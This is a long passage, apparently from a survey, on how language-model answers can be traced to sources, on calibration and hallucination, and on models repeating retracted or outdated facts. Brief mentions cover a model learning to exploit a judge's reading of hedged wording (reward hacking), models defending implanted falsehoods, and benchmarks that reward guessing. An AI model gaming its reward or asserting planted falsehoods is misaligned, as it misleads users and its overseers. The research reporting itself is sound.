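A developer who has kept the training data can search it for an answer's source without asking the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It compares each answer with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer. An alphabetical index of the training text allows all this to be done in about four and a half seconds.

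When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the model's training data and let the user open the original web pages. This can be as useful as a citation for someone checking a fact. But the tool's developers warn against treating the pages as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

A match can mislead. The words "the limit is 40 units" would match a page containing "it is no longer true that the limit is 40 units". Hundreds of pages may share a phrase, and the match doesn't show which of them affected the model. The model may also have learned the fact from a document that worded it differently, which an exact search will miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace*'s method often lost the source of longer pieces of code once someone had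 renamed the variables.

The bulletin caused the answer "40 units" if the model would not have given that answer without the bulletin in its training data. Retraining the model without each document in turn would test this, but would take an infeasible amount of computation. Influence methods use each document's gradients to estimate the result. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied one to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of web text. They measured a passage's effect by training the model on it for one more step and seeing how much more probable the answer became.

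The passages that stated a fact often did not have the largest effect on the model's answer. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the answer more probable. Many of the latter passages only reinforced a common name or the kind of answer the question called for. If the same happened with the water limit, pages full of other limits in "units" could have contributed as much to the answer "40 units" as the bulletin did. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models with more training, so the gap may be smaller in current systems.

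In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given fact or point of grammar, then tested whether three influence methods could pick those sentences out. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used made-up facts with known sources and found that redundancy and distractors make tracing less accurate, which matters because most real facts come with plenty of both.

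A more modest aim is to find a document that supports an answer, whether or not that document caused the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the crucial facts. Even with a complete list of candidates, the best text search put a supporting document in its top ten for only 37.3% of answers, and a ranking model trained to reject decoys did so for 52.2%.

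### What a correct citation restores

If a model answers "provisionally 40 units" in September and correctly cites the March bulletin, the user can check the answer against the bulletin just as if a retriever had fetched it. The citation also helps users recognize defeaters they would miss if the source were forgotten. For example, a user who has read that the agency withdrew the bulletin can tell that the withdrawal affects this answer.

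Once the user has read the bulletin, their support for the claim comes from the bulletin, even if the model's answer came from somewhere else, so the citation has served as a search result. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to correct a mistake, because removing a document that merely agrees with the answer may leave the cause of the mistake in place.

The model hasn't rechecked anything. It would cite the March bulletin as readily in September as in April, because it produces both the title and the figure from the same fixed weights. So the title isn't independent evidence for the figure.

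A user who doesn't open the source can rely only on the model's record of citing correctly. Roughly one in three or four citations from Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model is correct, which gives little reason to trust a title on sight. Limiting the model to real titles may make its mistakes harder to spot, because a search exposes an invented reference, while a real title on a related subject looks convincing until someone reads the document. When asked how Boston was widening access to communications technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds right but doesn't support the answer.

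The system could open each cited document and check the claim, but it would then need the document store that training was supposed to replace. Retrieval also gives better answers when the search tool is good. On the invented documents, Huang and colleagues' model was right 31.9% of the time from memory, while retrieval was right 62.2% of the time with a good search method and 19.8% when the search results were mostly poor. Citing from memory is therefore most useful where search is bad or unavailable but the user can still get the source. For instance, a nurse using a hospital computer with no outside connection could look up the cited page in a printed manual.

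## Whether a model's confidence reflects its support

When a model answers "40 units" without naming a source, its confidence is the only sign of support left in the answer. Researchers measure confidence by checking the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs, or asking the model how confident it is as a percentage.

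To score how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers often group its answers by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.30. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a wrong answer, the squared difference is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. Lower is better on both measures.

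### Why calibrated models invent facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model has to produce some falsehoods even if all its training data is true. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in the training documents appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be absent from the training documents.

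In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Such a model has to leave about 20% of its probability for statements it hasn't read. It can't tell which of those are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new statements it produces are false. With probability at least 1 − δ,

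hallucination rate ≥ *m* − *c* − 3*q*/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of training documents, *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*, *c* is the model's miscalibration, and *q* is the ratio of true claims to false ones. Suppose *m* is 0.20, *q* is one in a million, *n* is 100 million and δ is 0.01. The last two terms then total less than 0.001, so at least 19.9% of the claims a perfectly calibrated model produces will be false.

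The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training documents are all true and that false claims far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that claims the model hasn't read are all equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if unread claims can differ in frequency, an error term grows with the number of documents until the bound no longer constrains anything. The proof also assumes that the facts don't change, which rules out cases like the June notice.

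A model may reproduce the March bulletin's figure perfectly even if the bulletin appeared only once in its training data. This is consistent with the bound, which uses such facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. The falsehoods come from the missing facts, such as limits for contaminants that no training document covers. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of publications, since most titles appear many times in the training data.

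A developer can avoid the bound by giving up this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues, who extended the bound in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, note that a system never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Further training can reduce hallucination, but it can also make confidence less informative. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

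### What scoring rewards

Kalai and colleagues blame how developers test models for much of the hallucination that survives this further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, even at 1% confidence. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. The same incentive applies to a model with a search tool when the search finds nothing useful.

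They propose telling the model in the prompt that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If the model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline to answer. At 80% confidence, the expected score is +0.2. At *t* = 0.5, the penalty falls to 1 point, and the model should answer even at 60% confidence.

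The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. A web page by Kalai and colleagues gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so it would have scored higher under that penalty by declining them all. However, the test instructions didn't mention a penalty to either model.

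Some developers now reward abstention directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to answer factual questions from its weights only when it knows the answer, using questions written from its training documents. The developers first tried a five-level reward that ranked confident right answers above hedged right answers, and hedged wrong answers above confident wrong answers. They dropped it because the judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. A phrase such as "I believe the limit is 40" may therefore reflect what a judge rewarded more than how well the model learned the figure.

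### How much a stated percentage tells a user

Without special training, a model's stated percentage confidence can be a very poor guide to its accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026), untrained models' stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but those estimates came from the models' internal activity rather than their words, so training may not explain the whole gain.

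Confidence also depends on how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether the model had known the fact beforehand explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. A model might therefore state a limit for lead more confidently than a limit for a little-known solvent, even if it had learned the solvent's limit better.

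The training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found this across several ways of asking models for their confidence. It also compared how confident models were in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation and when it came from the user. A user who wants a second opinion on "40 units" might do better to present the figure as their own in a new conversation.

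Training can improve calibration without adding knowledge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small model only on mathematics. The model's calibration on SimpleQA came to rival that of some leading models of the time, although it got very few of the questions right. But the training needs correct answers to compare against. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to report as its confidence how consistently it gave an answer, and the model stayed overconfident because models often repeat their mistakes. Converting consistency into observed accuracy before training lowered the calibration error by 0.27, but didn't make the model any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

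### Trained facts and retrieved facts

The most useful experiment for a user of the bulletin would train one copy of a model on a set of facts, give another copy the same facts through retrieval, and compare their calibration. Literature searches turned up no such experiment. The available studies test either training or retrieval, with different models and questions, so comparing their results can't show which approach leaves a model better calibrated.

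Fine-tuning often damages calibration. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), most training methods raised the Brier score on a test of common misconceptions, and standard fine-tuning raised it by 14.7 points in one setting. New facts may not be the main cause, because *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) varied the mix of known and unknown material and found that known material caused the overconfidence. Accuracy leveled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, but with more unknown material, the two rose together. A developer who adds familiar facts to keep a model from losing old ones could therefore inflate its confidence.

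Repeated updates can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made a long series of changes to individual facts in a model's weights. General accuracy held steady, but a standard measure of how badly confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 in a control. A developer who checked only accuracy after each batch of bulletins would miss this damage.

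Retrieval doesn't make stated confidence trustworthy either. *NOVA* (2026) tested four models with passages from ordinary search tools and found an average calibration error above 0.4. In *CalibraRL* (2026), an untrained Llama model's calibration error ranged from 0.147 to 0.433 across three retrieval tests. The effect of retrieval depends heavily on the passages. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a helpful passage raised accuracy most for facts the model knew weakly or not at all. A set of unhelpful passages lowered accuracy even for facts the model could have given unaided.

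What a model has already learned may make its confidence less reliable when it answers from a text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models to rely less on recall and more on the text they are given. These models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, especially when the evidence was incomplete or misleading.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when the task is to judge how well established a claim is. In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to 48.7% of scientific statements from memory and 89.3% with search. This task is closer to recognizing that the number 40 is "provisional" than to recalling the number.

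### How evidence moves confidence

If a model's confidence reflects its support, it should change when the evidence does. On a Bayesian view, belief comes in degrees that behave like probabilities. Evidence for a claim should raise its probability, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant material should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. They gave the models questions with different kinds of evidence in the input and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows GPT-3.5's average results, in percent.

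| Evidence supplied | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Word problems: confidence | Word problems: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 7.8 |
| Correct | 94.3 | 84.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 93.1 | 2.3 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 76.5 | 6.6 |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 83.5 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Conflicting evidence barely lowered it on the science questions and raised it sharply on the arithmetic word problems, where the model was almost always wrong. Irrelevant passages on related topics lowered both confidence and accuracy on the science questions. Passages from an unrelated field did less harm, so the model may have treated the related ones as real evidence.

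The last row matters most for warrant. In the word problems, this evidence was a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, yet GPT-3.5 was almost as confident with it as with a correct solution. GPT-4o did better, with its confidence falling from 92.4% without evidence to 83.0% with the faulty solution.

These departures are less clear-cut than they look, because Kim and colleagues recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and new evidence can change the answer. If a model changes its answer from 40 to 60 because of a passage it has no reason to doubt, high confidence in 60 may be reasonable. A stricter test would track the probability of one fixed answer throughout.

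### Consistency as a sign of support

Someone who understands a fact can usually answer related questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used this idea to look for weakly held answers that ordinary measures miss. They found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, since other agents could know better, but the model's consistency was a poor guide to whether it would keep its answer when given misleading context.

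Their alternative score multiplies two quantities:

score = (share of correct answers to the question) × (geometric mean of the shares for related questions)

For the bulletin, the related questions might ask who set the limit, when, for which contaminant and whether it is final. Suppose the model always answers "40 units" but gets the related questions right 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. The score is the geometric mean of these four accuracies, about 0.35, whereas measuring repetition alone would give 1. Among answers that Qwen3 had repeated perfectly, accuracy under pressure from other agents fell by 17.6% for the third with the highest scores and 28.8% for the third with the lowest. The score helps predict which answers will stay correct under pressure, but many high-scoring answers still became wrong.

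Newly trained facts held up poorly under pressure. Xu and colleagues used reworded questions and answers to teach a Qwen2.5 model 100 facts it had got wrong. It then answered 92.4% correctly, but only 20.1% under pressure from other agents. Under similar pressure, the same model had kept 74.0% of its answers in the lowest-scoring group of older facts. The size of the gap is uncertain because the amount of pressure may have differed, and because Xu and colleagues had chosen older facts for which the model repeated its answers perfectly. Still, a high score on a test without pressure is weak evidence that the model will stick to a new fact in an ordinary conversation.

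They then trained the model to give the same answer whatever context came before the question, which raised average accuracy under stress from about 31% to 61%. They acknowledge that the same training could make a false claim harder to correct. Wang and colleagues' remedy carried the same risk.

A user can't easily apply this score, because it requires the correct answers to the related questions. Without them, the user can only check whether the model's answers agree with one another, but Slocum and colleagues' models defended implanted falsehoods with consistent supporting details. Xu and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, such as drinking-water limits.

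### Many answers and one claim

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not reflect the support for a particular claim, because calibration is measured over a set of answers. Kalai and Vempala mention a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day and is calibrated without considering that day's conditions. A model could similarly state 70% confidence in every contaminant limit it gives and be right about 70% of them, even though it took some figures from agency bulletins and others from a blogger's guesses.

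A claim can also have warrant when the model isn't calibrated. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in every answer but is right 60% of the time. It reads the agency's current notice, answers "25 units" and quotes the line. The notice fully supports that answer, even though the model is overconfident in general.

Even when a model's confidence is calibrated, its wording can overstate that confidence and mislead users. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, but phrases every one as "The answer is X."

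A reliabilist can reply that calibrated confidence is itself a kind of support. If a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence, the answers it gives at that level come from a reliable process and have some warrant, even if nobody can name their source. People rely on weather forecasts this way without knowing how the percentages were calculated.

The reply is good, but the model's record has to come from the kind of question the user is asking. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 about well-known facts and 100 about newly trained bulletins. If it gets 846 of the first group and 54 of the second right, it is right on 900 overall and looks perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on the bulletins is only 54%. A user who relies on the overall record when asking about a bulletin will be far too confident in the answer.

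The support that calibration provides can also lapse without any sign in the answer, because the record goes out of date. A model that was right to state 80% confidence in April would still state 80% in September, even if its sources had aged and fewer of its answers were right.

### Grading warrant by how far support persists

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, try to assess single answers directly. They deal with choices between two options that have no agreed right answer, and grade a recommendation by how widely it holds. Take the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Their procedure has four steps:

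1. Ask the same question repeatedly.
2. Reword it or reverse the order of the options.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as engineering students.
4. Ask about broader or related cases, such as high school students.

A recommendation gets "no warrant" if it first changes in the first or second step, "conditional warrant" if it first changes in the third, "basic warrant" if it first changes in the fourth, and "strong warrant" if it never changes.

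Across 100 questions, the number of recommendations graded "no warrant" ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for a small Llama model. The grades often did not match the models' stated confidence. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but neither recommendation passed the first two steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, and its recommendation passed every test.

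Higher grades from the models were associated with more agreement among people answering the same questions, significantly for six of the seven models. Agreement is an imperfect check because people can make the same mistake. On another 40 questions that experts had graded or reviewed in advance, the best model's grade matched the expected grade 60% of the time.

The proposal draws on philosophers who tie knowledge to what would happen in other circumstances. Robert Nozick asked whether someone would stop believing a claim if it were false, and Ernest Sosa asked whether the belief could easily have been false. Both consider changes in the facts, whereas Vardi and Sedoc's tests change the question. The difference may not matter much for a choice between laptops and tablets, because changing the student changes the relevant facts. It matters a great deal for a figure learned from a document.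 A model trained on the March bulletin could earn the top grade by picking 40 over 25 in every wording and every related case, yet fail Nozick's test because it would still pick 40 after the agency had lowered the limit.

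## Retracted and outdated claims in released models

After a model has been trained, a journal may retract an article the model learned from, or a newer figure may replace one it learned. Neither event changes the model's weights, so its answers from memory lack what Reynolds calls live answerability.

### Recognizing a retracted article

A retraction usually undercuts a finding without showing that it is false. In April 2026, Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested whether three open-weight models could identify 161 articles as retracted. Journals had retracted the articles before October 2023, and they were among the most discussed retractions online, so the models had a good chance of having learned about them. The models ran offline, so they couldn't search. Thelwall gave them each article's title and abstract and asked whether it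 was retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said.

OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B flagged 29 of the articles (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B flagged 19 (12%). All three flagged the same 14 articles, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and 125 articles received no flags. When a model flagged an article correctly, its explanation was still usually partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the official notice said that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

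Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full text, the models wrongly flagged an article 55 times and correctly cleared one 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11%. In another 46,968 runs, they gave no answer or didn't follow the format. Given only titles and abstracts, they produced 28 false flags, or about 0.06%. GPT OSS and Gemma produced all of the false flags from full text. The models often invented a detailed notice to go with a false flag, including one about a paper supposedly copying text and figures from three others.

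A "yes" from these models therefore means much more than a "no". After a "no", the odds that an article is retracted become

new odds = old odds × (share of retracted articles missed) / (share of other articles cleared)

For GPT OSS, the multiplier is about 0.82 (0.82/0.999). If a reader put the chance that an article was retracted at 10%, a "no" should lower it only to about 8%. A "yes" would raise it above 90%, though probably by less for a controversial article, because most of the MDPI articles were not notorious.

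Thelwall suggests that the models may have lost the information about the retractions, or may have stored it in a way that titles and abstracts don't bring up. When a model answered that an article wasn't retracted, the reason it gave was often that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, so it may have only scanned that text. The prompt may have encouraged this with its instruction to answer "from its title and abstract". Thelwall acknowledges that other prompts or models could give different results.

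The models couldn't have worked out an article's status from its quality either. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear methodological errors, they reported some in 58% to nearly 100% of the MDPI articles, depending on the model and journal.

### Repeating a retracted finding

An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. It examined whether the model flags articles that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, and whether it repeats their findings. The researchers first asked the model to grade the quality of 217 such articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles had an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The prompt didn't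 ask about retractions, so the model may have learned of some without using that information.

They then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out articles retracted only for duplicate publication or breaches of ethics, because those faults needn't undermine a finding. Of the model's answers, 43.8% were that the claim was true, 13.0% that it was partly true, 9.5% that it was consistent with research and only 1.1% that it was false. Most of the rest were that the claim was uncertain or not established.

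Some of these claims may be true, since other studies could support them, but at least one is false. The model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, but the only fossil of this supposed species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the article in 2012. The model gave more cautious answers on some health topics. It expressed doubt in all ten answers about five of the claims, three of which concerned COVID-19.

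Repeating a retracted finding can do more harm than failing to flag a retracted article, because someone who asks about cheetahs may never see the article's title and so has no reason to check whether it was retracted. If the model learned of the retraction but fails to connect it with the finding, the result resembles forgotten defeat, except that the notice is still on the journal's website.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

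Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date their training data ends, but a model may have learned little about the months just before that date. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, notes that Anthropic publishes a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff" for this reason. *HALLMARK* also found that a late cutoff wasn't enough to make a model reliable on recent papers.

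The cutoff can also differ by topic. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and measured which version a model predicted best. They called the date of that version the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they best predicted versions from around 2019. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain many old copies of the same text. Another is that deduplication software misses copies with small differences. By September, the June notice about the water limit might likewise be outnumbered by dozens of pages that still give the limit as 40.

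For the more recent *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, tested models on them, and looked for dates after which a model's scores dropped. They also asked the models for their own cutoffs.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
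| GPT OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect two stages of training, the second on less data. But more than ten models from different developers have a drop in February 2023, so the questions may get harder there. Some models also refuse questions about recent events, which lowers their scores even if they have learned the answers. Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date.

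Thelwall chose retractions from before October 2023, assuming this would leave at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The figure for GPT OSS weakens that assumption. If the model has little reliable knowledge after September 2023, it may never have learned about the latest retractions in the sample, but this can't explain why it missed much older ones.

A user may get no sign that an answer is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It didn't mention that the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, or that the model's information might be old.

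### Old answers from models that have learned the new ones

Models sometimes give an old answer even though they have learned the new one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the changes. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in that they gave the new province for at least half of the old addresses tested when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Depending on the model, 14% to 100% of answers gave only the old province.

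Adding "as of" and a recent date to the question raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100%. Putting the date in the system prompt usually helped less. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, with today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. Using old addresses in the questions may have made old answers more likely, so these rates could be lower for questions that use current names.

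Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a similar but smaller effect with 8,746 changes of office, such as a company getting a new chief executive. They tested four open-weight models and considered only changes where the model had learned the newer name. The models still favored the older name in 4% to 10% of these cases. Starting the prompt with a date reversed that preference 61% to 81% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also tried to use the models' internal activity to detect when they favored the older name, but the detector did little better than guessing.

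Someone who asks "What is the water limit as of September 2025?" may therefore get 25 from a model that would otherwise answer 40. Including the date can help only if the model learned the June notice, which a model trained in April couldn't have done.

### Retraining, editing and unlearning

Suppose a reservoir contains 30 units of a contaminant, which met the old limit of 40 but exceeds the new limit of 25. A developer who corrects the limit in the model also needs to correct any output that describes the reservoir as compliant.

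The most direct remedy is to train the model again with the June notice. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, consider training from scratch too expensive for frequent updates. Continuing to train the existing model costs less but can damage what the model learned before. Neither approach removes the old figure if copies of the March bulletin stay in the data.

Vietnam's reform gives some idea of how well models learn a correction and its consequences from ordinary training. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the new province for all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name. But even when the question mentioned the reform, they gave the right new ward only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively. Four other models or model families could give the new province for 68% to 84% of old addresses but the new ward for at most 4%. A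 model can infer a ward's new province from the merger of provinces, but it has to learn the ward's new name separately. The judgment about the reservoir is more like the new province, because a model can infer it from the new limit. Without a reminder of the reform, though, most of the models that had learned of it seldom gave even the new province.

Editing changes a fact in the weights without retraining the whole model. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the weights that link a subject to an answer and alter them, so that the model now gives 25 as the contaminant's limit. The edit targets that link without computing its consequences. Phan and Nguyen note that researchers have built tests of whether edits spread to related facts, but that even the tests based on real changes usually insert each change separately. A single event often changes thousands of facts. A successful edit of the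 limit is therefore weak evidence that the model will judge the reservoir correctly.

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain material. It could suit a withdrawn bulletin that has no replacement, but when a limit has changed from 40 to 25, it removes the old figure without supplying the new one. It can also leave the reservoir claim in place if the model learned it from another page. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, report that earlier research has tended to find traces of the removed material that are hard to eliminate.

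### Keeping facts outside the weights

Limited memory language models avoid much of this problem by design. Their developers train them to look facts up in a database and to store as few as possible in their weights. An operator can then delete or replace a fact without retraining. In July 2026, Raeesi and Roed audited one such model, with 382 million parameters, to see whether deleted facts really disappeared. They asked about each fact under three conditions:

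1. The fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
2. The operator has deleted the fact, including versions under other names, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
3. The operator has deleted the fact and turned the search off.

A correct answer in the third condition, with search off, must come from the model's weights. An answer that is correct in the second condition, with search on, but not in the third depends on other database entries. Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights only 0.11% of the time. With search on, whether it still gave the deleted answer depended on what else was in the database.

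| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, search on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Differently worded entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States. The model recovered the answer from another entry that listed the city as the government's seat. In a different database, the model answered New York City after the same deletion, because it retrieved the entry for the country's largest city. The system was set to use the closest entry even when nothing matched well, so a stricter setting might have prevented some of these answers.

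Deletion can therefore remove a fact almost completely from this model's memory without correcting what other entries imply. An operator who changes the limit to 25 would still have to find and change an entry listing the reservoir as compliant. The audit tested only single facts and deletions, so it doesn't show how the model reasons from a replaced figure. It also didn't compare the model with an ordinary one of the same size, which might have remembered few of these facts anyway.

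### Updating what the model reads

Retrieval offers a similar advantage for ordinary models, because updating the index can correct the next answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on real reversals and found that the models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. From memory, all 12 models did well on long-settled medical reversals, but accuracy on recent ones fell to 61% for a small Qwen model and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5.

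The same tendency to follow a document causes errors when the index is out of date. When GPT-5.5 was given one outdated document per question, it got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong that it had answered correctly without retrieval. Ranking newer documents higher reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only when the documents' dates were accurate.

Specialized search tools can have this problem too. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the articles. Three tools made for researchers never answered all five correctly for any article.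 One of them, SciSpace, included 8 of the 15 articles in its overviews or lists without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several research tools rely on rarely updated databases, but they couldn't tell whether a tool had failed to find the retraction or had failed to use it.

A model can also answer from memory instead of a current page. Phan and Nguyen describe earlier research in which models accepted a coherent document that contradicted their memory, but often answered from memory when they also had a document that agreed with it. An index that contains both the March bulletin and the June notice could produce this situation. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, small models that hadn't learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, while five models that had learned about it did so at most 5% of the time. What a model has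 learned could therefore help it choose between conflicting pages, though those five models also differed from the others in size or developer, which may explain part of the gap.

Operators can reduce the risk by removing or clearly marking replaced pages. They also have to make sure the model searches at all. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides 4,031 questions labeled by how often their answers change, which developers could use to test whether a system recognizes which questions need a current source.

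### What outsiders can't tell

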